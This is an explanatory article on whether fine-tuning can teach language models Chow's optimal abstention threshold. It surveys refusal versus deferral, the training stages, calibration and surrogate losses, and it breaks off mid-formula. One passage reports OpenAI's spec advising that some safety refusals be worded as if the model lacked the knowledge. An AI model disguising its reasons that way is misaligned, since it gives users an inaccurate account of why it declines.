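# Can fine-tuning teach language models a Bayes-optimal abstention rule?

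## Abstaining, refusing and deferring, and how language models are trained

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. People ask chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, all kinds of factual questions. The models answer some of them incorrectly, often in wording as confident as that of their correct answers. Researchers therefore try to train models to withhold answers that would probably be wrong.

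In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe asking three chatbots in November 2025, "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude gave the name of an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong; a correct answer is Production Guild of Great Britain. A system facing such a question can answer and risk an error, abstain by saying "I don't know", or defer by passing the question to, for example, a larger model or a person.

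### Abstention, refusal and deferral

Abstention means declining to answer because the answer may be wrong. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, use the example of asking who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*. The novel doesn't exist, so any author a model names is made up, whereas the model should answer the same question about *Pride and Prejudice*. Abstaining can also be appropriate when a question is ambiguous. More than one film is called *Casino Royale*, so a model that gives a single release date may have picked the wrong film.

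Refusal means declining a request because fulfilling it may cause harm. In the same set of examples, the request is for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock. The model may be able to write one, but that ability is irrelevant to the decision or even a reason to refuse, since a correct tutorial does more harm than a botched one.

Deferral means handing the question to another model or a person to answer, as when an image classifier sends an unclear scan to a radiologist. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, treat the choice between predicting and deferring as learnable from samples of the expert's decisions. In the version in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), each expert charges a fee, and consulting one is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee. Suppose an error adds a loss of 1, the model is right 60% of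 the time on questions of some kind, and the fee is 0.2. Consulting an expert who is right 90% of the time reduces the expected loss by 0.3, which is more than the fee, but consulting one who is right 75% of the time reduces it by only 0.15.

A deferring system has to estimate someone else's accuracy as well as its own, and *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) uses this difference to distinguish deferral from abstention. In *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, Mao (2025) more formally treats abstention as the special case of deferral with a single expert and a constant cost. "I don't know" then takes the place of the expert, and the system doesn't need to estimate its accuracy.

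Much of the literature uses these words more loosely. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), counts every refusal to answer as abstention, whether the query has no answer, the model lacks the knowledge, or a reply would go against human values. Its formal model gives each of these three grounds a score between 0 and 1, and the system abstains fully if any score is 0. This is a sensible way to describe a chatbot's overall behaviour, but it is less suited to testing whether a model declines at the right moments, because an abstention prevents a wrong answer while a refusal may prevent a correct one, and the two mistakes have different consequences.

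A transcript does not always show whether a model abstained, refused or deferred. "Sorry, I can't help with that" could come from a model without an answer or from one with a dangerous answer. In its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) recommends wording some refusals as abstentions. If a user probes whether certain chemicals combine into a weapon, the model should reply that it is not aware of any such application. OpenAI expects such cases to be extremely rare in normal use. If a user asks whether to buy a particular stock, the model should decline to give direct financial advice and may suggest a licensed professional. This resembles deferral, except that the user has to find the professional. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, quoted in *Open problems with Claude's constitution*, lets the model withhold its reasons for declining as long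 as it is open about not helping.

Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety also look similar inside the models. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 213 sets of four matched prompts: one that a model should decline for lack of knowledge, one that it should decline for safety, and an answerable twin of each. They compared the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. In each of six models with seven to nine billion parameters, the average shift in activations from the answerable twin to the declined prompt pointed in a similar direction for both kinds of refusal, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer of closest agreement (1 would mean the same direction). A simple classifier trained to detect the safety cases also classified the knowledge cases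 with 80–86% accuracy. Training on the knowledge cases and testing on the safety cases gave only 58–63% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

When Itai and colleagues added the direction for one ground to the activations of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the model's rate of declining on the other grounds also changed. These are all small models, and the result may differ in the largest ones. Still, it suggests that training a model to say "I don't know" could also change its refusals, and vice versa. Son and colleagues saw a similar effect while preparing their models. When they trained for safety refusals before knowledge-based ones, general capability and correct answers to factual questions fell substantially; the opposite order preserved both.

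### How developers train a language model

Training comes in stages. The first is pretraining, and everything after it counts as fine-tuning.

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters so that it gives more probability to the word that actually comes next in an enormous body of text. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that word. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that no statement in this text is labelled true or false. With enough data, a model learns regular patterns such as spelling, but one-off facts have no pattern to learn. Kalai and colleagues proved a lower bound on errors for a simplified version of the problem. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound holds even if the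 training text is free of errors and contains many abstentions.

Supervised fine-tuning continues training with the same kind of loss on a much smaller set of prompts, each with a target reply. It is usually called instruction tuning when the replies show how to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning is the most direct way to teach abstention. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes the common recipe of asking the model a large set of questions and then making "I don't know" the target reply to each one it answered wrongly. The loss rewards the model for reproducing the target words, so whether its own answer would have been right affects training only through the choice of targets.

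The remaining stages use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates a response y to a prompt x and receives a numerical score, the reward r(x, y). Researchers call the model a policy, and write π(y | x) for the probability it gives to y. Training follows the policy gradient, which raises the probability of responses that earn high rewards and lowers that of the rest. It uses only responses that the model samples, so a reward for "I don't know" has no effect on a model that never produces that response.

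In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes indirectly from people. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) describes the usual three steps. Developers first fine-tune the model on example replies. People then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns to score the preferred response higher. Its loss is −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where r(x, y) is its score for response y to prompt x, y₊ is the preferred response, y₋ is the other one, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Finally, developers train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Using a reward model saves money because it can rate far more responses than people could, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains.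 But its score predicts what people would prefer, and people can prefer a confident false answer.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the key or a program passes its tests. Another textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), traces the method from Tülu 3, which applied it to instruction-tuned models, to DeepSeek R1, which scaled it up for reasoning. The developer sets the reward for each outcome, so an abstention can be scored between a correct answer and an error.

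A raw reward is hard to interpret because models usually answer easy questions correctly. The algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) therefore samples several responses to the same prompt and computes each one's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward. If one of four responses is correct and the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct response has an advantage of 0.75 and the others have −0.25 each. If all four earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. GRPO then divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can change how much a penalty for errors counts.

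A policy trained only to maximize reward can drift far from its starting model. To limit this drift, developers often subtract a KL anchor from the reward. The anchor is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the policy's own responses, where π is the policy and π₀ is the starting model. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses, and it grows as those probabilities move apart.

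Real training pipelines combine these methods. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the developers of this reasoning model used GRPO for both RLHF and RLVR, with a fairly strong KL penalty of 0.1 only in RLHF. Running RLHF after RLVR slightly weakened the model's reasoning, so they ran the two at the same time. Several training objectives may therefore contribute to a chatbot's habit of saying "I don't know", and outsiders can rarely tell which one is responsible.

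### Coverage, selective risk and calibration

Suppose a model has a best guess for each of ten questions and states a probability that each guess is right. It gives the user its guesses for the first five questions and abstains on the others.

| Question | Stated probability | Best guess | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | right | answers |
| 2 | 0.8 | right | answers |
| 3 | 0.8 | right | answers |
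| 4 | 0.8 | right | answers |
| 5 | 0.8 | wrong | answers |
| 6 | 0.4 | right | abstains |
| 7 | 0.4 | right | abstains |
| 8 | 0.4 | wrong | abstains |
| 9 | 0.4 | wrong | abstains |
| 10 | 0.4 | wrong | abstains |

Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers, here 50%. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers, here 20%. If the model had answered every question, coverage would have been 100% and selective risk 40%.

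Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Kalai and colleagues use the statistician Dawid's example of a weather forecaster: it should rain on about 30% of the days when the forecast is 30%. The model in the table is perfectly calibrated because four of its five guesses at 0.8 are right, and two of its five at 0.4. A model that stated 0.6 for every question would also be calibrated, because six of the ten guesses are right, but its probabilities would be useless for deciding which questions to skip. Conversely, a model that stated 0.95 on the first five questions would be overconfident but could still abstain on the same five as before.

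Two models differ widely on these measures in OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of the questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong, which gives a coverage of 48% and a selective risk of about 54%. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong, which gives a coverage of 99% and a selective risk of about 76%. o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher. But if a correct answer scored +1, an error −1 and an abstention 0, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini −51, both lower than the zero a model would get by always abstaining.

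### What it would take to learn the best policy

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −λ, and let q be the probability that the answer is correct. The best policy is to answer exactly when q exceeds a threshold t, which depends only on λ. It is named after C. K. Chow, whose analyses Mao dates to 1957 and 1970. Statisticians call it Bayes-optimal because no other policy has a higher expected score given the true probabilities. Fine-tuning can teach a language model to follow this policy only if four conditions hold.

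1. The training objective must have the rule as its optimum. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading fails here, because a guess has some chance of earning a point and an abstention has none.

2. The optimiser must reach that optimum. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) contains a proof that a penalty for errors has the threshold rule as its optimum, and also an analysis of how training can miss it: as the model comes to abstain nearly always, the gradient of the reward fades, and the pull of the KL anchor fades with it.

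3. The model must apply the right threshold. Stakes differ from one question to the next, and Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up acronym does less damage than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. One fixed threshold, however well a model has learned it, will be too strict for the first or too lax for the second.

4. The model must have a usable estimate of its own correctness. It has no access to q itself, only to whatever its parameters and the prompt reveal about it. The estimate has to separate likely successes from likely failures, which the flat 0.6 does not, and it has to be accurate near the threshold, where a small error changes the decision.

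## The optimal rule: answer when the chance of being right exceeds a threshold

The rule is decades older than language models. *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (Chow, 1957) studied machines that read printed characters. Poor printing and electrical noise made some characters hard to identify, and the machine could reject these instead of guessing. Chow treated this as a problem in decision theory, assigning a loss to each consequence and taking the action with the lowest expected loss. The same calculation applies to a language model that can answer a question or abstain.

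### Deriving the threshold

With scores of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for an error, an answer that is correct with probability q has an expected score of

q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ.

Abstaining always scores 0, so answering is better exactly when q > λ/(1 + λ), which is the threshold t. When q equals t, both actions have the same expected score.

A penalty of λ = 3 gives a threshold of t = 0.75. If q is 0.6, answering has an expected score of 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. If q is 0.8, the expected score is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2, so it should answer. With no penalty, t is 0 and guessing is always worthwhile. A penalty of 9 raises t to 0.9, and a penalty of 99 raises it to 0.99.

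The expected score of answering can also be written as (1 + λ)(q − t), so the expected loss from a wrong decision grows with the distance between q and t. With λ = 3, answering at q = 0.74 loses only 0.04 points on average, while answering at q = 0.25 loses 2. Small misjudgements near the threshold therefore lose few points unless λ is large. Far from the threshold, the exact value of q doesn't affect the decision. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, it makes no difference whether the probability is 0.88 or 0.96 (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020). In principle, then, a system could learn which side of t each question falls on without learning q.

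### The same rule on other scales

Researchers write the scores in several ways. OpenAI proposes a penalty of t/(1 − t), which is λ written in terms of t. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) also uses a version in which the penalty never exceeds 1. Work on classifiers usually uses losses instead of scores. For example, *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) assigns a loss of 1 to an error and c to an abstention. The table shows these losses as negative scores.

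| Scale | Correct | Abstain | Error | Scores at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −λ | 1, 0, −3 |
| Bounded penalty | 1 − t | 0 | −t | 0.25, 0, −0.75 |
| Reward for abstaining | 1 | t | 0 | 1, 0.75, 0 |
| Rejection cost c = 1 − t | 0 | −c | −1 | 0, −0.25, −1 |

Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, never changes which action has the highest expected score. For example, multiplying scores of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −3 for a wrong answer by 0.25 gives 0.25, 0 and −0.75. Adding 0.75 to each of these gives 1, 0.75 and 0, and then subtracting 1 gives 0, −0.25 and −1. On all four scales, the best policy is to answer when q > t, where q is the chance of being right and t is the threshold.

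### A guaranteed accuracy, and why it is not enough

A system that follows the rule answers only questions with q > t. Its accuracy on those questions is the average of their q, and an average of numbers above t is itself above t. He and colleagues write this as

Pr(correct | answers) = E[q | q > t] ≥ t.

With λ = 3, at least 75% of the system's answers should be correct, if it gives any. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, credit Chow with an equivalent result from 1970, that the rejection cost is an upper bound on the probability of error. Both results assume that the system knows the true q and follows the rule exactly.

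A system can meet the accuracy target without following Chow's rule. Suppose a system gets 80 questions, 40 easy ones with q = 0.95 and 40 hard ones with q = 0.6, and λ is 3. Under Chow's rule, it answers the easy questions and skips the hard ones, for an expected score of 40 × 0.8 = 32. A system that answers all 80 is right 77.5% of the time, so it meets the 75% target. But it loses an average of 0.6 points on each hard question, so its expected score is only 8. A system that answers just ten of the easy questions has an accuracy of 95% and also has an expected score of 8.

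An experiment that reports only accuracy on answered questions therefore can't show that a model has learned the rule. He et al., who train models towards accuracy targets, recognise that a model can comply better with its target just by abstaining more, so they report an average score alongside compliance.

### Optimal given what the system knows

The probability q depends on the information available to the system. In the previous section's table of ten questions, the model was right on four of five guesses at a stated probability of 0.8 and on two of five at 0.4. Suppose a second system makes the same guesses, but its only information is its overall accuracy of 60%, so its q is 0.6 on every question. If it follows Chow's rule exactly, it answers all ten questions when λ is 1, because the threshold is 0.5, and scores 6 − 4 = 2. When λ is 3, it answers none and scores 0.

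The model with the two stated probabilities answers five questions under either penalty, and scores 3 when λ is 1 and 1 when λ is 3. A system that could identify every correct guess would answer six questions and score 6. All three systems are Bayes-optimal relative to their own information. Extra information can't lower the best attainable expected score, because a system could ignore it, but the rule doesn't supply that information. A language model that answers everything may have failed to learn the rule, or it may have learned the rule but be unable to distinguish its good guesses from its bad ones. An experimenter has to measure the model's information separately from its decisions to find out which.

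The rule also needs the true probability of being right, but a real system has only an estimate. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class. For example, suppose a model states a probability of 0.8 for both history and geography questions but is right on 65% of the former and 90% of the latter. At t = 0.75, it should answer the geography questions and abstain on the history ones, which no single cut-off on the stated probability can achieve. A separate cut-off for each subject can, because it corrects for the error in that subject's estimates.

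A stronger objection, which Mao and colleagues attribute to Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, is that abstaining below a confidence threshold is generally suboptimal unless the predictor is already the best possible classifier, and that a system should learn a separate function for when to abstain. This is a serious problem for thresholds on a model's raw confidence score, but it doesn't refute Chow's rule. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that for any fixed classifier, however poor, the best way to abstain is still a threshold on the true expected loss of that classifier's answers. A separately learned function can be better than the raw score because it can approximate that expected loss more closely.

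### Questions that don't fit the simple scores

Many questions have several acceptable answers. A model asked for a prime number between 10 and 20 might give 11, 13, 17 and 19 a probability of 0.25 each. All four are prime, so q is 1 and the model should answer. If it instead compared the probability of its most likely answer, 0.25, with t = 0.75, it would abstain. These two probabilities are the same in character recognition, where each character has one true label, but they can differ widely in free text.

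Ambiguity can lower q even when the model knows the facts. Suppose 70% of the people who ask for the release date of *Casino Royale* mean the most recent film. A model that knows every date then has q = 0.7 for its best single date. But it could also answer with the date of each film, which would have q close to 1, so this is the reply to compare with abstaining.

When answers can be partly correct, the decision depends on the expected loss, not just the chance of being right. Under the general rule given by Franc and colleagues, a model chooses the answer with the lowest expected loss and abstains if that loss is higher than the loss from abstaining. Suppose a user asks when and where a composer was born, λ is 3, and a reply with one of the two facts right scores 0.2. A model with a 50% chance of getting both right, a 40% chance of getting one right and a 10% chance of getting neither has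 an expected score of 0.5 + 0.08 − 0.3 = 0.28. Abstaining scores 0, so the model should answer, even though its chance of a fully correct answer is well below 0.75. If partial replies are allowed, it might do better by stating only the fact it is more confident about.

Some errors are also more serious than others. Mao and colleagues describe telephone systems where a misunderstanding may cancel a bank customer's credit card or send a pharmacy customer the wrong medication, while abstaining only means switching to a human operator. If the cost varies from question to question, so does the threshold. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule in this form, with a rejection cost c(x) for each input x and a threshold of 1 − c(x).

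The penalty can also depend on which wrong answer the system gives. Suppose someone asks whether a mushroom is edible. Wrongly saying "edible" loses 99 points, and wrongly saying "poisonous" loses 1. The threshold is then 0.99 for "edible" and 0.5 for "poisonous". If the mushroom is edible with probability 0.9, the expected score is −9 for "edible" and −0.8 for "poisonous", so the system should abstain. If it is poisonous with probability 0.7, the system should answer "poisonous".

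Finally, the user may never state the penalty for a wrong answer. OpenAI suggests that evaluations put t in the prompt, though whether models can follow such an instruction is a separate question. If t isn't given, the system has to assume something about λ, and the best threshold can then depend on the scale used for scoring. Suppose nine in ten users have λ = 1 and the tenth has λ = 19, and the system can't tell them apart. On the scale 1, 0, −λ, the average penalty is 2.8, which gives a threshold of about 0.74. On the scale 1 − t, 0, −t, the best threshold is the average of the users' own thresholds, about 0.55.

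Both scales give the same decision for any one user, but they weigh users against each other differently. On the scale with λ, a correct answer is worth the same to everyone. With the bounded penalty, the gap between a correct answer and an error is the same for everyone, so the cautious user counts for less. Chow's rule doesn't determine which scale is fairer, but a developer who trains one default threshold into a chatbot implicitly chooses between them.

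### Fixing the coverage or the error rate instead of the cost

Some applications avoid stating costs by setting a limit instead. In the two versions El-Yaniv and Wiener describe, the system must either keep its coverage above a given level and make as few errors as possible, or keep its selective risk below a given level and answer as much as possible. They plot risk against coverage, and each objective, including one with a fixed cost, corresponds to one point on the curve.

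The coverage version goes back to Chow, who in 1957 considered minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate. Suppose a radiologist has time for 20 of every 100 scans. The classifier should handle the 80 scans with the highest q and leave the other 20 to the radiologist. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) proves that, for two-label problems, abstaining on the most ambiguous inputs is optimal for any data distribution, with ties broken at random. In this version, the threshold depends on the whole pool of scans. If the scans get harder, the threshold falls so that the classifier still handles 80 of them.

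In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) prefer to limit the risk. They argue that meaningful costs are hard to work out in many applications, such as the cost of disengaging a car's autopilot. Their method starts from a trained classifier, a confidence score and a set of labelled examples held back from training. It searches for a confidence cut-off and, for each candidate, uses the binomial distribution to compute an upper bound on the true error rate among accepted examples. The user chooses the error limit and the acceptable probability of exceeding it.

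On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, their network misclassified about 6.5% of images when it answered on all of them. With the error rate limited to 1% and a 0.1% chance of exceeding that limit, the system classified 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With a limit of 5%, it classified 96%. The confidence score only has to rank the images, so it need not be calibrated. *Learn then Test* (2021) uses a similar binomial bound to control selective risk on ImageNet, a much larger image collection.

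Franc and colleagues prove that a fixed cost, a coverage limit and a risk limit all lead to the same kind of policy, a threshold on expected loss. The thresholds differ, however, and the one under a risk limit can be lax. Suppose again that there are 80 questions, 40 with q = 0.95 and 40 with q = 0.6, and that at most 20% of the answers may be wrong. The policy with the highest coverage answers all the easy questions and a random 30 of the hard ones, and gets 56 of the 70 right on average. It answers questions on which it has a 40% chance of being wrong because its low error rate on the easy questions keeps the overall rate within the limit.

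With t = 0.8, λ is 4 and answering a hard question would lose one point on average, so Chow's rule would skip all the hard questions. A promise of 80% accuracy is therefore much weaker than a promise to answer only when the chance of being right is at least 80%. Someone who asks just one question, a hard one, benefits little from an average that includes other people's easy questions.

### When the system can ask for help

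When the model can defer to a helper, the fixed threshold is replaced by the previous section's comparison between the penalty for asking and the expected reduction in loss. Suppose the helper is right with probability h, the model is right with probability q, and asking carries a penalty of c, in units where an error carries a penalty of 1. The model should then defer exactly when h − q > c. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves that no other policy has a lower expected loss in cascades, where one model handles what it can and passes the rest to a model that uses more compute. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* contains the same rule without a penalty for asking.

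*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) points out that the fixed cost in Chow's rule corresponds to an expert's known accuracy. Abstaining at a threshold of t = 0.75 is like passing the question, without penalty, to a helper who has a 75% chance of being right on every question.

Real helpers are better at some questions than others, so a system that decides based only on its own confidence can defer the wrong ones. Suppose a small model is right on 70% of medical questions and 50% of legal questions. The helper is a medical specialist who is right on 95% of medical questions but only 55% of legal ones, and asking the helper carries a penalty of 0.1. The helper's advantage, h − q, is 0.25 on medical questions, which exceeds the penalty, so the model should defer those. It should answer the legal questions itself, because the advantage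 there is only 0.05.

A confidence threshold of 0.6 does the reverse, because the model is less sure about law. On one question of each kind, the expected loss, including errors and fees, is 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.65 for the optimal policy and 0.3 + 0.55 = 0.85 for the threshold policy. The threshold policy is therefore worse than never asking for help, which has an expected loss of 0.8.

Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the model's own confidence is enough when the helper is equally accurate on every question, or more generally when ranking questions by q gives the same order as ranking them by q − h. They find that it can also fail when labels are noisy. If the recorded answers to some questions are effectively random, the model will have low confidence and pass them on, but the helper can't do any better, so the fee is wasted.

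If the system may also abstain, it should compare all three expected scores. On the scale 1, 0, −λ, answering is worth (1 + λ)(q − t), deferring is worth (1 + λ)(h − t) minus the fee, and abstaining is worth 0. With λ = 3, q = 0.6, h = 0.9 and a fee of 0.4 on this scale, answering is worth −0.6 and deferring 0.2, so the system should defer. If h were 0.8, deferring would be worth −0.2, so the system should abstain.

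The helper may also have information that the model lacks, such as a patient's medical history. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* allows for this. In that case h is harder to estimate, because the model has to estimate how likely the helper is to be right without that information.

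## When minimising a training loss yields the optimal rule

Chow's rule describes the best policy, but a developer still needs a training objective that leads a model to it. Gradient-based training can't directly minimise the average cost over the training examples, with a cost of 0 for a correct answer, 1 for an error and c = 1 − t for an abstention. The gradient is zero except where the model's decision changes, so it doesn't show how to adjust the parameters. Suppose a classifier scores a wrong label 1.2 and "abstain" 1.0, so it answers and the cost is 1. If a small change in the parameters moves the scores to 1.15 and 1.1, the classifier still answers and the cost is still 1. The cost drops to c only where the two scores cross.

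*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* notes that minimising the deferral version of this cost exactly is NP-hard even in simple settings, so no known algorithm solves the problem efficiently in general. Developers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother function that stands in for the true cost. Bartlett and Wegkamp (2008), in *Classification with a Reject Option using a Hinge Loss*, proposed one for problems with two labels. It is convex, so an optimiser can't get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one.

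A surrogate loss can be easy to minimise even when the rule that minimises it is not optimal. Suppose a developer gives a classifier an extra output for "abstain" but trains it with ordinary cross-entropy on labelled examples. No example has the label "abstain", so the loss is lowest when that output has a probability of zero, and the classifier never abstains.

### Two kinds of guarantee

A surrogate loss is Bayes-consistent if, for every data distribution, driving its expected value to its minimum also drives the expected true loss to its minimum. Both minimums are taken over all functions of the input. The guarantee holds only in the limit, and it doesn't cover a model whose expected surrogate loss is still slightly above the minimum, or a family of models that can't represent the best function.

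An H-consistency bound covers both cases. H is the family of models available to the training run, such as all parameter settings of one network. Mao and colleagues define the bound as an inequality that holds for every model in H:

(true cost of the model) − (lowest true cost in H) ≤ f(surrogate loss of the model − lowest surrogate loss in H).

The function f never decreases, and in a useful bound it approaches zero as its argument does. If f(ε) = 2√ε, for example, a model whose surrogate loss is within 0.0001 of the lowest has a true cost within 0.02 of the best in the family. If its surrogate loss is only within 0.01 of the lowest, its true cost is only guaranteed to be within 0.2 of the best. That guarantee is very weak when λ = 3, because a model that always abstains has a true cost of 0.25.

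For limited families, the full inequality has an extra term on each side, called the minimisability gap. The gap is the lowest expected loss of any single model in H minus the expected loss from picking the best model in H separately for each input. It is zero when H contains every function, but usually positive otherwise. When it is positive, the right-hand side stays above zero even if training finds the best model in H.

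### "Abstain" as an extra label

One design adds "abstain" to the classifier's labels. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1, and the classifier outputs whichever option has the highest probability. For a constant cost, the loss in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* becomes

−log p(y) − t log p(abstain),

where y is the correct label. The literature writes the weight t as 1 − c.

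Mao and colleagues derive this form from the true cost. Let 1{·} equal 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The cost is then

1{output ≠ y} + t · 1{output ≠ abstain} − t.

A correct answer gives 0 + t − t = 0, an error gives 1 + t − t = 1, and an abstention gives 1 + 0 − t = c. The two conditions are ordinary classification errors, one against the correct label and the other against the label "abstain". Replacing each with a cross-entropy term and dropping the constant gives the loss above.

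To find its minimum, fix an input and let q_y be the true probability that label y is correct. The expected loss is

−Σ q_y log p(y) − t log p(abstain).

This is a sum of terms −w log p, where the weights w are the q_y and t. The derivative of each term is −w/p. At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one option to another must leave the loss unchanged to first order, so w/p has to be the same for every option. Each probability is therefore proportional to its weight. The weights add up to 1 + t, which gives

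p(y) = q_y/(1 + t) and p(abstain) = t/(1 + t).

"Abstain" has the highest probability exactly when every q_y is below t, which is Chow's rule.

With λ = 3, "abstain" gets a probability of 0.75/1.75, or about 0.43, on every input. A label with a 0.8 chance of being correct gets 0.46, which is higher than "abstain", while one with a 0.6 chance gets 0.34, which is lower. The probability of "abstain" is therefore a fixed threshold for the top label and contains no information about how hard the input is.

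*Generalizing Consistent Multi-Class Classification with Rejection to be Compatible with Arbitrary Losses* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2022) shows that classification with abstention is ordinary classification on altered data. The altered data includes an extra copy of each training example, with the label "abstain" and a weight of t. The paper proves that a classifier's expected penalty exceeds that of Chow's rule by exactly (1 + t) times its excess error rate on the altered data. Any training loss that is consistent for ordinary classification, including cross-entropy, is therefore consistent here too. The copies resemble the weighted "I don't know" examples that developers can mix into fine-tuning data, except that every question gets one, including the easy ones.

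The design can fail when the family of models is too simple. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, give an example with inputs spread over a disc. On one side of a straight line, the two labels are equally likely, so the classifier should abstain. On the other side, a second straight line separates the labels perfectly. Two linear functions can describe this policy, one for whether to answer and one for which label to give. But a linear classifier with an "abstain" score can't represent it, because the region where that score exceeds both label scores generally has a bent boundary. A large neural network can represent the policy, so the problem mainly affects small classifiers.

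### Deferral, and probabilities above 1

The deferral version of the loss replaces the constant t with a record of whether the expert was right on each example:

−log p(y) − 1{expert is right} · log p(defer).

If the expert is right with probability h on a given input, the same derivation gives p(defer) = h/(1 + h). The system then defers when h exceeds the largest q_y, which is the optimal rule when asking the expert carries no penalty. The system does not need a separate estimate of h.

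A user might still want to know how likely the expert is to be right. Solving for this probability, h, gives p(defer)/(1 − p(defer)). Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, point out that this estimate exceeds 1 whenever p(defer) is above one half. This can't happen at the exact minimum of the loss, but it happens often in practice. They trained a system on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five of the ten categories and 20% of the time on the others. The estimate was above 1 on 39.4% of the test images.

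Rounding those estimates down to 1 left an average calibration error of 7.58 percentage points. Verma and Nalisnick's alternative loss trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label and another for whether the expert is right. It is also consistent, and had a calibration error of 3.01 points with no drop in accuracy.

*In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* traces the problem to treating deferral as another label. The label probabilities have to sum to 1, but the expert's accuracy is a separate quantity that can take any value from 0 to 1. The paper proves that every loss of this type that treats all the options symmetrically has the same defect. A consistent loss can therefore lead to good decisions while the probabilities behind them are unusable, which matters to a developer who wants to show users a confidence level or change the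 threshold after training. The paper fixes this by using a softmax for the labels and a separate estimator for the expert.

*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that the cross-entropy and one-vs-all deferral losses are not "realizable H-consistent", even with one expert. This means that minimising either loss over a set of systems H may fail to find a system with zero true cost, even when H contains one.

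### A separate rejector

Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016), in *Learning with Rejection*, train a predictor, which chooses the label, together with a rejector r, which decides whether to answer. The system abstains when r(x) ≤ 0. Their motivation is again that the family of models is limited. Suppose the inputs lie on a line, the predictor answers "positive" to the right of some cut-off, and the labels are unreliable only at the far left, so the system should abstain there. If it instead abstains whenever an input is close to the predictor's cut-off, it rejects a band around the cut-off, and changing the band's width doesn't fix this.

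For two labels, Cortes and colleagues give a convex surrogate loss that is Bayes-consistent. The excess true loss is at most 1/(t(2t − 1)) times the excess surrogate loss, where t is the threshold. This factor is about 2.7 at t = 0.75 and about 18 at t = 0.55, so the guarantee weakens as t approaches one half.

With more than two labels, the natural extensions fail. Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection*, explain why. Chow's rule depends only on the probability of the top label, whereas these losses also depend on how the remaining probability is spread over the other labels. For one of the losses they study, the expected loss on a given input is

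A·exp(αr) + c·exp(−βr),

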